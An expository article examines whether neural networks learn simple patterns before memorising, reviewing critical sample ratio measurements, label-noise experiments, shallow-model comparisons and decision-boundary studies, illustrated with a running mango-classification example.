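# Do neural networks learn simple patterns first? Evidence from decision boundaries and from agreement with shallow models

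## What the claim says, and the ideas needed to test it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights. Training sets those weights so that the function fits a collection of examples. Many researchers hold the simple-first claim, which is that a network learns simple patterns early in training and learns complicated patterns or memorises individual cases later. The best-known early statement of the claim dates from 2017, and much of its appeal came from a puzzle that had appeared a few months earlier.

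Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. A network learns from 50,000 of the photographs, called the training set, and is tested on another 10,000, called the test set, which play no part in setting its weights. One network with about 1.65 million weights correctly classified every training photograph and 85.75% of the test photographs. The researchers then gave every training photograph a random label, so that a frog might be labelled "truck", and trained the same network with the same settings. It matched all the random labels in the training set but classified 9.78% of the test photographs correctly, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network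 fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

This was a problem for the standard account of generalisation, which is success on examples outside the training set. That account relied on capacity, roughly the range of labellings that a class of functions can fit. When capacity is small enough, a theorem guarantees that training and test accuracy are close. But here the same network had a gap between the two of 14 percentage points on true labels and 90 on random labels. Any guarantee that depends only on the network, and not on the labels, has to allow for the gap of 90, so it cannot explain the gap of 14.

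A network trained on random labels can only memorise, which means fitting examples one by one without using a shared pattern. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) proposed that real data are different because networks "learn simple patterns first, before memorizing". When they made some of the training labels random, the network reached its best accuracy on new, correctly labelled images before it had fitted the random labels. If training generally works this way, a network's ability to memorise need not do much harm, because the network learns the shared patterns first.

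### A classifier in two dimensions

A CIFAR-10 photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers, which is hard to picture as a point in space. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses mangoes instead. Each mango has a colour, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and a softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy), so it is a point in a square. A classifier is a rule that gives each point a label, here "good" or "bad", and its decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes.

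Suppose a buyer has tasted 100 mangoes and labelled each one good or bad. Ninety fit a simple rule that a mango is good if its softness is above 0.5 and bad otherwise. Five are soft but also very brown, and are bad because they are overripe. The buyer wrote down the wrong label for the last five. A straight line at softness 0.5 classifies 90 of the 100 correctly. A line that bends around the soft, brown corner gets 95 right. Getting all 100 right also requires small islands around single mangoes, and these will lead to wrong predictions about new mangoes. The simple-first claim predicts that a network trained on these points passes through roughly these stages, in this order.

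The network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, typically replaces a negative result with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights start at random values. A loss function *L* measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reduces that loss in small steps. Each step uses a small random batch of training examples to compute the gradient ∇*L* (how fast the loss would change with each weight), then replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η∇*L*, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. An epoch is one pass through the training set, so training on the mangoes in batches of ten takes ten steps per epoch. If we save the network after each epoch, we can redraw its boundary on the square or record which mangoes it now classifies correctly. The network's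 learning order is the order in which it starts to classify the mangoes correctly.

A shallow model is any classifier other than a deep network (one with many layers). The simplest is the linear classifier, which computes *a* × colour + *b* × softness + *c* and labels a mango "good" when the total is positive. Its boundary is always a straight line, so it stays at about 90 on the buyer's mangoes.

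A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the boundary with the widest margin, that is, the greatest distance to the nearest training points on either side. In its basic form that boundary is straight too. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel it can curve. The machine then scores a new mango *x* by the sum

Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²) + *b*,

where *x*ᵢ is a training mango, yᵢ is its verdict (+1 or −1), and training sets the weights αᵢ. Each training mango with a nonzero weight pulls the points around it towards its own verdict, and the pull fades with distance at a rate that γ controls. A small γ gives a gentle curve round the overripe corner, whereas a very large γ gives every mango its own island, slips of the pen included.

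A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree applies a chain of threshold tests (softness above 0.5? colour above 0.8?), so its boundary runs in horizontal and vertical steps. The trees are each built from a random portion of the examples and features, and the forest's prediction is their majority vote. "Shallow" describes how a model is built, and a shallow model such as a forest or an RBF machine can still have a very intricate boundary.

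*Classifier comparison*, a page in the documentation of the scikit-learn software library, draws decision boundaries side by side on toy data and warns that the intuition they give may not carry over to real datasets. A flat boundary separates data much more easily in thousands of dimensions than in two.

### Three versions of the claim

Researchers use "simple patterns first" for at least three different statements.

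- The function version concerns the whole map from inputs to labels: early in training, the boundary across the square is something like a straight line. Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, defend a claim of this sort.
- The feature version concerns the quantities on which the verdict depends. Softness is a simple feature, and some elaborate combination of softness and colour is a less simple one. The lecture notes by Theodosis, in *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, put it this way: networks "tend to learn simple (but still predictive!) features first".
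- The example version concerns individual cases: the mangoes that the network gets right early are the easy ones. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starts, and found that it got many real images right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When the inputs were pure noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce.

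These three claims seem distinct, because the mango example shows how one can be true without another. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) connects them, but it starts by listing "easy examples are learned first" and the learning of simpler functions earlier in training as separate phenomena.

After its first few training steps, a network might answer "bad" for every mango. No function is simpler, because this one has no boundary. Yet the examples it gets right include the five overripe mangoes, which are hard, and any good mango that the buyer marked "bad" by mistake. The function version of the claim holds here, and the example version fails. A second network might have a ragged boundary that runs through the gaps between the points and happens to classify the 90 ordinary mangoes correctly and the other ten wrongly. It has learned the easy examples first, but with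 a complicated function. A third network, whose answer depends only on softness but flips at twenty different softness values, uses one very simple feature to compute a complicated function.

The step most often taken without argument is the one from easy examples to simple patterns. Arpit and colleagues conjectured that some examples are easy because simple patterns explain them. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) gives a rival explanation, in which an example is easy when it has a lot in common with other examples, so that their gradients point the same way and each step on one also helps the rest. Difficulty then depends on the other examples in the training set. If the buyer had tasted 500 overripe mangoes instead of five, the network might well have learned the brown corner early, although the corner would have been no simpler.

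### First, or in the end

The simple-first claim is about the order in which a network learns patterns during training. Simplicity bias is the broader tendency of trained networks to end up with simple functions, regardless of the order in which they learned. A network whose decision boundary starts as a straight line and ends up enclosing five separate regions fits the simple-first claim, even though its final function is not simple.

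A network can also reach a simpler solution after a more complex one. This happens in grokking, where a network memorises its training set and only much later begins to get test examples right. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, tracked this in a network trained on 30% of the cases of division modulo 97. They fitted a polynomial to the network's output along a straight line between two data points, then added up the degrees of the polynomial's terms, each weighted by the size of its coefficient. A wigglier output gives a higher total. The total rose while the network memorised, peaked near the point where its performance on unseen cases improved, and then fell.

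Much of the evidence that people cite for simplicity bias does not track how networks change during training. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes work on networks with randomly chosen weights. Many settings of the weights give the same function, and functions with short descriptions turn up most often, by orders of magnitude. This pattern exists before training and may or may not last. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the scale of the random starting weights and looked for its effects in the trained network. Under SGD with a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% to 58.6% depending on the starting weights, although every network fitted more than 99.5% of the training set. Under a well-tuned standard recipe, the difference disappeared. They measured accuracy and not simplicity, but the result is reason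 enough not to infer what happens during training from random networks.

### What "simple" can mean

Das and colleagues remark that the literature uses "several inequivalent notions of simplicity". Five of them matter most for the simple-first claim.

Arpit and colleagues count a function as simple if its boundaries are few, or at least far from the data. In work on spectral bias, a simple function is one with low frequency, meaning that its output varies slowly as the input changes. Kalimeris and colleagues measure simplicity by closeness to a linear classifier. For Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, a simple function is one with a short description. On their account, a learner balances the length of the rule against the length of its list of exceptions, so a special clause for overripe mangoes shortens the total only once there are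 enough of them. This also gives an order, but the order depends on the amount of data, not on training time. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) ranks patterns by the statistics needed to detect them: first the average of each class, then the correlations between pairs of inputs, then relations among three or more.

Three rules for mangoes show how much these notions differ. The first is "good if softness is above 0.5". The second is "good if brown and soft, or green and hard". The third is "good if sin(1000 × softness) is positive", which cuts the square into stripes about 0.003 wide. The mangoes are spread evenly over the square for the first and third rules, and sit in four equal clumps near its corners for the second.

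| Meaning of "simple" | Softness above 0.5 | Brown and soft, or green and hard | Sine stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few or distant boundaries | One line | Two crossing lines, far from every mango | 318 lines, some close to every mango |
| Low frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Close to linear | Yes | No | No |
| Short description | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low-order statistics | Class averages differ | Averages agree, correlations differ | Both nearly agree |

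If we write brown as +1 and green as −1, soft as +1 and hard as −1, and call the two numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂, the label in the middle column is *x*₁*x*₂. Colour alone carries no signal about this label. The average of *x*₁ times the label over all the mangoes is the average of *x*₁²*x*₂, which equals the average of *x*₂ because *x*₁² is always 1, and that average is zero. The same is true of softness, and therefore of every weighted sum of the two.

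With more inputs, this rule becomes parity, the product of some unknown subset of *d* inputs that are each +1 or −1. Theodosis's notes show that a network with at most 4*d* units can compute parity, and sketch a proof that gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in *d* to learn it. Parity is therefore a counterexample to the claim if "simple" means having a short description, since networks do not learn it first, or in practice at all. It is not a counterexample if "simple" means close to linear, because parity is then as far from simple as a pattern can be.

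The claim that networks learn low frequencies first sounds similar to the claim that they learn low-order statistics first, but *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for a science of training dynamics, points out that neither is a straightforward generalisation of the other. It suggests that networks may really be learning first the patterns that occur often in the training data, and that these patterns may be simple because of nature or the way people collect data.

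Measuring simplicity by description length has its own problem, because the length depends on the language used. The sine rule is short only in a language that already has a symbol for sine. The classical theorem ties generalisation to the capacity of a whole class of functions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. They conclude that even if networks do learn simple patterns first, this explains the networks' success on new data only where the data contain simple patterns that hold beyond the training set.

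### What the two main arguments test

The first argument for the claim, from Arpit and colleagues, is based on how the decision boundary changes during training. They measure the critical sample ratio, which is the share of data points that have a differently classified point within a small fixed distance. This addresses the function version of the claim, where "simple" means having few boundaries or boundaries far from the data. A low ratio does not identify which features the network uses or which examples it classifies correctly.

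The second argument comes from *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Shallow Learnable Examples First?* (Mangalam and Prabhu, 2019). It compared deep networks with fully trained shallow models, including random forests and support vector machines, and found that the networks first learn to classify the examples that the shallow models classify correctly. This addresses the example version of the claim, with "easy" meaning easy for a particular shallow model. A random forest or an RBF support vector machine can draw an intricate boundary, so agreement with one does not show that the network's own function is simple at that stage. Neither argument directly tests the feature version, which requires knowing in advance which features the data contain and which of them is the simple one.

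## Data points near the decision boundary during training

With two inputs, we can judge a classifier's complexity by drawing its decision boundary and counting the regions it creates. We can't do this with 3,072 inputs, so Arpit and colleagues instead estimated how many data points lie close to the boundary. They reasoned that a boundary that cuts the input space into many regions will pass near many points, so a function with few points near its boundary is probably simple.

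### The critical sample ratio

Suppose a network gives an input *x* one score for each class, *f*₁(*x*) to *f*ₖ(*x*), and predicts the class with the highest score. The input *x* is a critical sample if there is another input *x̂* such that

arg maxᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ≠ arg maxⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x̂*) and ‖*x* − *x̂*‖∞ ≤ *r*.

The first condition means that the network predicts different classes for the two inputs. The second confines *x̂* to a box around *x*, in which each pixel can change by at most *r*. The critical sample ratio (CSR) of a dataset is the number of critical samples divided by the number of data points. It doesn't depend on the true labels. For example, an image of a frog that the network classifies as a truck is not critical if the network also classifies every input in the box around it as a truck.

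For the rule "good if softness is above 0.5" and a box with *r* = 0.05, the critical mangoes are those with a softness between 0.45 and 0.55. If the mangoes are spread evenly over the square, about one in ten is critical, so the CSR is about 0.1.

A box in 3,072 dimensions contains far too many points to check, so Arpit and colleagues search it with an algorithm that starts at *x* and repeats four steps:

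1. Compute how a class score changes with each pixel, and keep only the sign of the change (+1 or −1).
2. Move each pixel by α times its sign, plus β times a random number from a standard normal distribution.
3. Move any pixel that has left the box back to the nearest wall.
4. If the predicted class has changed, stop and count *x* as critical. Otherwise start again from step 1, up to a maximum number of rounds.

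The search sets α to 0.25, β to 0.2 and *r* to 0.3. Without the random noise, it would be the fast gradient sign method applied repeatedly. That method is a standard way of finding adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to change a network's prediction). It gets stuck wherever the gradient is zero, and the noise lets the search escape.

Finding an *x̂* proves that a point is critical, but the search can miss one that exists, so the measured CSR is a lower bound on the true CSR. This matters mostly if the share of critical samples missed varies between networks or epochs. It may well vary, and then part of a measured difference in CSR comes from the search.

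In a footnote, Arpit and colleagues describe a box size of 0.3 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, about a third of one grey level, as too small for a person to notice. They reached the same conclusions with other box sizes.

### What happened to the ratio during training

Arpit and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two layers of 4,096 units on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10 they trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. To add noise, they either used random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done, or replaced images with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the real data.

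Arpit and colleagues first compared three versions of CIFAR-10: the original, one with all random inputs and one with all random labels. They measured the CSR on a validation set, which isn't used to set the weights. The CSR rose gradually and then levelled off in all three cases, and it was higher for both kinds of noise than for real data. They concluded that networks learn gradually more complex functions during training, and that noise requires more complex functions than real data does.

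They then replaced between 20% and 80% of the training data with noise. More noise raised the CSR and lowered validation accuracy. With random labels, validation accuracy peaked while training accuracy was still low, then fell as the network fitted them. The CSR increased greatly as the network moved from fitting real data to fitting noise.

According to another footnote, the CSR on the training images rose at first and then fell. Arpit and colleagues explain that the loss function they used keeps decreasing as the network becomes more confident, even after it classifies an image correctly, so training keeps pushing the boundary away from the training images. This explanation is plausible, but late in training the network's function would be getting simpler if we judged by the CSR on training images, and staying equally complex or getting more complex if we judged by the CSR on validation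 images. Both values come from the same function at each epoch, so the CSR must depend on where the chosen points lie as well as on the function's complexity.

### Whether a low ratio means a simple function

For a linear classifier with two classes, we can work out which points are critical. The classifier computes *w*·*x* + *b* and predicts a class from the sign. Changing input *i* by *r* changes the total by *r*|*w*ᵢ|, and if we choose the direction of every change so that they all add up, the total moves by *r* times the sum of the |*w*ᵢ|. Nothing inside the box moves it further. A point is therefore critical when

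|*w*·*x* + *b*| ≤ *r* Σ|*w*ᵢ|.

The threshold on the right-hand side grows with the number of inputs. Only softness has a weight in the mango rule, so the threshold is *r*. With 3,072 inputs, each weighted +1 or −1, and *r* = 0.3, the threshold is 921.6.

The share of photographs below that threshold depends on how widely their totals are spread. Suppose each pixel varies with a standard deviation of 60 on the 0–255 scale and the signs of the weights are random. The totals then have a standard deviation of roughly 60 × √3,072, or about 3,300. If they follow a bell curve centred on the boundary, about 22% of the photographs are critical. If we instead rescale the pixels to run from 0 to 1 and keep *r* at 0.3, the standard deviation of the totals falls to about 13 and every photograph is critical. That isn't the scale Arpit and colleagues describe, but the choice of weights can have a similar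 effect without rescaling. If the weights alternate between +1 and −1 from one pixel to the next, the total is a sum of differences between neighbouring pixels. These differences are mostly small in a photograph and tend to cancel, so most photographs could fall below the threshold. A straight boundary can therefore have a CSR near 1.

A classifier with an intricate decision boundary can have a CSR of 0. Pixel values on the 0–255 scale are whole numbers, so two different photographs differ by at least 1 in some pixel. Boxes of radius 0.3 around them can't overlap, so a function could assign any label to each box. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives every input the label of the closest training photograph. If it measures distance by the largest difference in any pixel, every point in the box around a training photograph is closest to that photograph. The classifier's CSR on distinct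 training photographs is therefore 0, even if every label is random. Arpit and colleagues themselves give nearest-neighbour classification as the paradigm of memorisation.

These are constructed cases, and CSR may track simplicity better in trained networks. For instance, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) found a strong correlation between a function's CSR and its error. Arpit and colleagues also compared networks with the same architecture and box size, which removes some of the problem with scale. But the definition of CSR doesn't imply that a function with few data points near its decision boundary is simple, so that claim needs separate evidence.

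The CSR may rise early in training simply because the network starts with hardly any boundary near the data. A network with random weights often puts nearly all inputs in the same class. To tell ten kinds of photograph apart, it has to move boundaries in among the data, which tends to raise the CSR whatever shape those boundaries have. For example, a linear classifier for mangoes might start with its line outside the square, at a softness of 1.2, and move it down to 0.5 during training. Its CSR would rise from 0 to 0.1, even though its boundary would be a single straight line throughout.

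So the early rise in CSR is roughly what we'd expect from any classifier that starts out nearly constant and learns something. To find out how much of the rise comes from this, one could measure the CSR of a linear classifier as it trains on the same photographs and subtract its rise from the network's. The 2017 experiments don't include this comparison.

The near-constant predictions at the start of training can't explain the other two findings, though. A network near its best validation accuracy on ten classes already predicts all ten, so the further rise in CSR while it fits random labels must have a different cause. Networks trained on noise also end up with a higher CSR than networks trained on real data, although both start from random weights. We would expect both findings if fitting a wrong label creates a small region with that label around the training point, and some validation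 points happen to be near these regions.

### The evidence that remains without the ratio

The best-supported conclusion in the paper by Arpit and colleagues is that a network trained with some random labels learned most of what it would learn about real images before it memorised those labels. The accuracy curves are enough to show this, without the CSR or any other measure of complexity. Such a network can raise its accuracy on correctly labelled validation images only by learning patterns that connect images to their true labels, and in the experiments this accuracy peaked well before the network had fitted its training set.

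But the argument doesn't show that networks learn simple patterns before complex ones. The experiment compares patterns that many examples share with random labels, which follow no pattern. It doesn't compare simple real patterns with complex ones. If a network learned an elaborate rule that covers most of the training set, and only afterwards memorised the exceptions, its accuracy curves would look the same.

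It also matters what counts as memorisation. Arpit and colleagues define it by example, as whatever networks do when they train on noise. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, a survey, found no widely adopted definition, and some that contradict each other. They favour one due to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, which compares networks trained with and without a given example (*x*, *y*):

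mem(*x*, *y*) = Pr[*f*(*x*) = *y*, trained with the example] − Pr[*f*(*x*) = *y*, trained without it].

A photograph of a frog mislabelled "truck" has a score close to 1 once the network has fitted the label, because a network trained without that example would almost never classify it as a truck. An ordinary frog with the right label has a score close to 0, because the network can learn to classify it from the other frogs. But a frog photographed from below might also score close to 1, even though its label is correct. Label-noise experiments show when networks fit mislabelled examples but not when they fit unusual, correctly labelled ones, which matter more if the claim is about real data.

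The paper's other experiments mostly test whether real data contain shared patterns at all. In one, which compared 100 networks after a single epoch, real images differed in difficulty, while random inputs did so only by chance. Chance alone would give the error rates of the 1,000 examples a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points, just as the number of heads varies between sets of 100 coin tosses.

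When real images were given random labels, difficulty varied less across examples than with real labels, but more than chance would produce. Arpit and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks still used some shared patterns, and the first-layer filters of a network trained on random labels support this interpretation. The result also limits what we can conclude from the experiment about real data, since an image with a random label might be easy just because several similar images happened to get the same label. Uneven difficulty is therefore good evidence that examples affect one another during training, but weak evidence that the easy ones follow a simple rule.

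Two more experiments also suggest that networks don't fit real data by brute-force memorisation. Arpit and colleagues measured how strongly the loss later in training depended on each training example. In a small network trained on 1,000 shrunken images of digits, only some of the real images had a large effect, whereas nearly all the random ones did. They also increased the size of the training set and recorded how many epochs the network needed to fit it perfectly. That number grew much faster when the set contained random inputs. New real images, unlike random ones, partly repeat what the network has already learned from earlier images. Neither experiment shows much about the order in which networks learn.

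### Repetitions since 2025

Arpit and colleagues inferred from overall accuracy that the network learned the random labels last. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tracked each mislabelled example. They replaced a share of the MNIST labels with randomly chosen wrong ones and trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units, using ten random starts for each share. After every epoch, they counted how many mislabelled digits the network assigned to their true class and how many it assigned to the wrong class on the label. They treated the second group as memorised.

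| Labels replaced | Mislabelled digits assigned to their true class at epoch 5 | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch when 10% of wrong labels were memorised | Epoch when 50% were memorised | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
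| 80% | 82.8% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 86.3% | 20.0% |

This clearly confirms the 2017 sequence. At epoch 5 the network had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels and classified most mislabelled digits correctly. This is possible even with 80% of the labels replaced, because the correct label is still the most common one for each digit. For example, 20% of handwritten sevens still have the label 7, while each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 9% of them.

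Baygorrea and Gomes also replaced every label with a wrong one, so the only pattern the labels shared was that no digit had its correct label (a seven, for example, was never labelled 7). Test accuracy was below chance from the first epoch and ended at 0.5%, where guessing would give about 10%. The network did not memorise half of the individual labels until around epoch 21. It first learned the pattern in the errors, which was common to the whole training set but useless for reading digits.

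The sequence also appears in transformers, the kind of network behind language models. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of them with a wrong answer, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the true sum is 5485). By step 4,000 the model gave the true first digit for nearly 100% of the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

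After the model had memorised the wrong answers, Du and colleagues converted the activity in each layer directly into an answer. On the mislabelled sums, the third of the four layers gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. The last layer gave the memorised digit about 100% of the time and the correct one about 0%. The model apparently still worked out the correct sum and then overrode it, so in this case at least, memorisation didn't erase the general pattern.

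*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer convolutional network in a simplified setting. Each input has a signal part, which is the same vector for every example apart from a sign that gives the true class, and a noise part, which is random and different for every example. Fewer than half of the labels in each class are wrong. The paper proves that training passes through a stage in which the network classifies every example by its true class, including the mislabelled ones. Later the noise determines the network's output for some of the mislabelled examples, and the network fits their wrong labels. The proof assumes many input dimensions, small starting weights, and a signal that is neither too weak nor too strong relative to the noise, so the sequence may not occur in other settings.

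### Exceptions

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, report the opposite order. They trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, after replacing some of the answers with random wrong ones. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones with several training algorithms. Each training step used the whole training set rather than a small batch. Liu and Lu suggest that when only a few labels are wrong, each wrong example gets a larger push from the combined gradient. They expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches.

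A test on MNIST, presented as a sign that the effect is more general, doesn't support that claim. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels after one step and only 2.86% of the correct ones. Suppose it also gave the true class for about 2.86% of the mislabelled digits. The other 97.14% of its answers for those digits were spread over nine wrong classes, so a randomly chosen wrong label would match by chance about 97.14 / 9 = 10.79% of the time, almost the same as the observed 10.87%. With 20% wrong labels, the prediction is again 10.79%, and the observed figure is 10.75%. The network seems to have memorised nothing at that point and to have been worse than chance at recognising digits. One step later, it matched 46% to 48% of the correct labels and about 6% of the wrong ones.

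The result for modular addition is harder to attribute to luck, because with 113 possible answers a network has only about a 1% chance of matching a wrong answer by chance. But networks grok on this task, so their early fit to the correct answers is probably memorisation too. If so, the experiment compares two kinds of memorised example, and the network learns the shared pattern after memorising both. That is still an exception to "real patterns first", and Du and colleagues mention grokking as a counterexample to any general rule of this kind.

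Another exception is that validation accuracy can peak after a network has fitted the random labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 photographs, plus 1,400 photographs of cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Small or shallow networks behaved as in 2017, with test accuracy falling while they fitted the cars. Larger, deeper networks reached their best accuracy on new cats and dogs only after they had fitted every random label, and lost little or nothing afterwards. The result was much the same with other loss functions and training settings. When the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars, the larger networks again peaked late, but some then lost noticeable accuracy.

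This means that the time of the peak isn't a reliable sign of whether a large network memorises first. A network could gain most of its accuracy before it fits the random labels and a little more afterwards, and still peak late. Counting the answers on mislabelled examples, as Baygorrea and Gomes did, is a better test. It also separates two ideas that often go together, namely that memorisation comes late and that it does harm.

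Boncoraglio and Zdeborová worked out when it does harm in a simpler model, which predicts labels from a fixed measure of similarity to the training examples, as a support vector machine does. A share ε of the training labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule. The similarity measure has a linear part of strength μ₁, which learns the rule, and a remaining part of strength μ⋆, which can fit individual labels. Training to the end makes predictions worse than stopping earlier exactly when

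μ₁/μ⋆ > [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2).

The threshold is about 0.83 when 20% of the labels are random, and about 0.16 when 80% are. The order of learning isn't fixed in this model either. If the random starting values are large enough, the model can fit the random labels long before it finishes learning the rule.

### Labels that are wrong for a reason

Nearly all of this evidence comes from labels that researchers corrupted at random. People who work with badly labelled data rely heavily on the assumption that examples with a consistently small loss probably have correct labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls this assumption a cornerstone of the field's algorithms and traces it to the 2017 paper. Han, Huang and colleagues proved that it holds in their simplified setting.

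Labelling mistakes in real datasets are usually less random than artificial ones. An annotator who can't tell wolves from huskies will mislabel many similar photographs in the same way, and a network can learn that mistake as a shared pattern. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) notes that nobody had yet tested the findings from artificial noise on real labelling errors in a controlled way, and introduces a dataset of wrong labels from the web for doing so. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) notes that methods which assume networks fit correct labels first often work better on random errors than on realistic ones. We should expect this if networks first learn whatever many examples have in common, regardless of whether it is simple or true.

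## Other measurements of the decision boundary

In the 2017 experiments, the CSR rose as networks trained, but a low CSR does not guarantee a simple function. Other researchers have measured decision boundaries in different ways. Most studied only fully trained networks, so their results are relevant to simplicity bias but not to the order in which networks learn patterns. The few who measured networks during training found different patterns, depending on what they measured and where in the input space they looked.

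### Scores for finished networks

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* compared CSR with another notion of simplicity, based on how often a function turns up when we draw a network's weights at random. The researchers used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and 10,000 MNIST training images, labelled as even or odd digits. They treated each possible labelling of 100 further images as a separate function. To get functions of varying accuracy, they randomly flipped some of the correct labels. They estimated how probable each function was among random networks that fit the training images. Functions with a lower CSR tended to be more probable, and the probabilities spanned many orders of magnitude.

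This is some support for CSR as a measure of simplicity. But the complex functions in this test were just the correct answers with random mistakes added, so the result mostly repeats the 2017 contrast between real and random labels. It doesn't show whether CSR would rank two real patterns correctly.

Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, built a score from points on the boundary itself. They draw a line from a training example in one class to an example in the other, and find the point on the line where the network is most undecided. Many such pairs give a cloud of boundary points. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, divides the variance of this cloud among *n* perpendicular directions. If direction *i* has a share *p*ᵢ of the variance, the score is

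−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *n*.

For the mango rule "good if softness is above 0.5", every boundary point lies on one line, so the score is 0. If the points spread equally in all directions, the score is 1. A smooth circle also scores close to 1, so Guan and Loew mostly apply the score to short stretches of the boundary.

Guan and Loew trained three networks to tell cats from dogs and scored the complexity of their decision boundaries, with lower scores meaning simpler boundaries. The average scores were 0.850, 0.877 and 0.887, and the test accuracies were 73.0%, 62.6% and 58.3%, so networks with lower scores predicted better. Two networks trained on breast cancer data showed the same relationship. However, Guan and Loew used test accuracy as the "ground truth" for simplicity, so the experiment can't test whether the score measures simplicity separately from whether simple boundaries predict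 better.

When the data have many dimensions, even a flat boundary can score close to the maximum. The breast cancer data have 30 features, so the points on a flat boundary can spread in 29 directions. If they spread equally in all of them, the score is log 29 / log 30, or 0.99. Guan and Loew also warn that a score means nothing for a single model, and that a complex boundary can get a low one.

Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, avoided some of these problems by working mainly with two-dimensional data, where they could see the boundary and count its straight segments. They looked for signs of the boundary's complexity in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. A few directions in weight space usually have much larger second derivatives than the rest. Moving the weights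 in one of these directions shifts a section of the decision boundary, and networks with more complicated boundaries had more of these directions.

Sabanayagam and colleagues' most relevant result is that the simplicity of the final boundary depends on the starting weights, not only on the architecture and the data. Ordinary training on three clusters of points gave a simple boundary and two unusually large second derivatives. Another network, trained on the same data but started from weights that fitted random labels, ended up with a much more complex boundary and more large second derivatives. They also report that the link between the Hessian and the boundary holds throughout training, so the Hessian might be useful for tracking complexity, but they compared simple and complex boundaries only in finished networks.

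### Distance to the boundary during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how far images lie from the boundary after every epoch. CSR counts the images with a boundary inside a fixed box, whereas this method estimates the distance itself. For a linear classifier with two classes, the distance from *x* to the boundary is

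|*w*·*x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖.

A deep network has no such formula, so they used an algorithm called DeepFool. It treats the network as linear around the image, moves the image to where that linear version would change class, and repeats this until the real prediction changes. The length of the total move is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because a shorter route may exist.

They trained a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and a fully connected network on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST they averaged the distance to the boundary over 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Before training, the images were very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped after one epoch, then declined over the rest of the 40 epochs they plotted, steeply at first and more slowly later. They report that the decline continued when they trained for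 longer.

After the first epoch, this agrees with the rise in CSR on validation images. In these networks, the images started close to the decision boundary, so an initial lack of any boundary near the data can't explain the change.

Mickisch and colleagues found that training and test images both kept getting closer to the boundary, with no significant difference between the two. The result for training images is harder to reconcile with the 2017 finding that the CSR on training images eventually fell.

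But the distance can shrink without the boundary becoming more complex. Suppose all good mangoes have a softness of 0.9, all bad ones have a softness of 0.1, and every mango has a colour of 0.5. A straight line at softness 0.5 is 0.4 away from each mango. If we tilt the line by 60 degrees around its midpoint, it is still straight and still separates the two groups, but its distance from each mango is now 0.4 × cos 60° = 0.2. With thousands of pixels, a flat boundary could tilt in many more directions.

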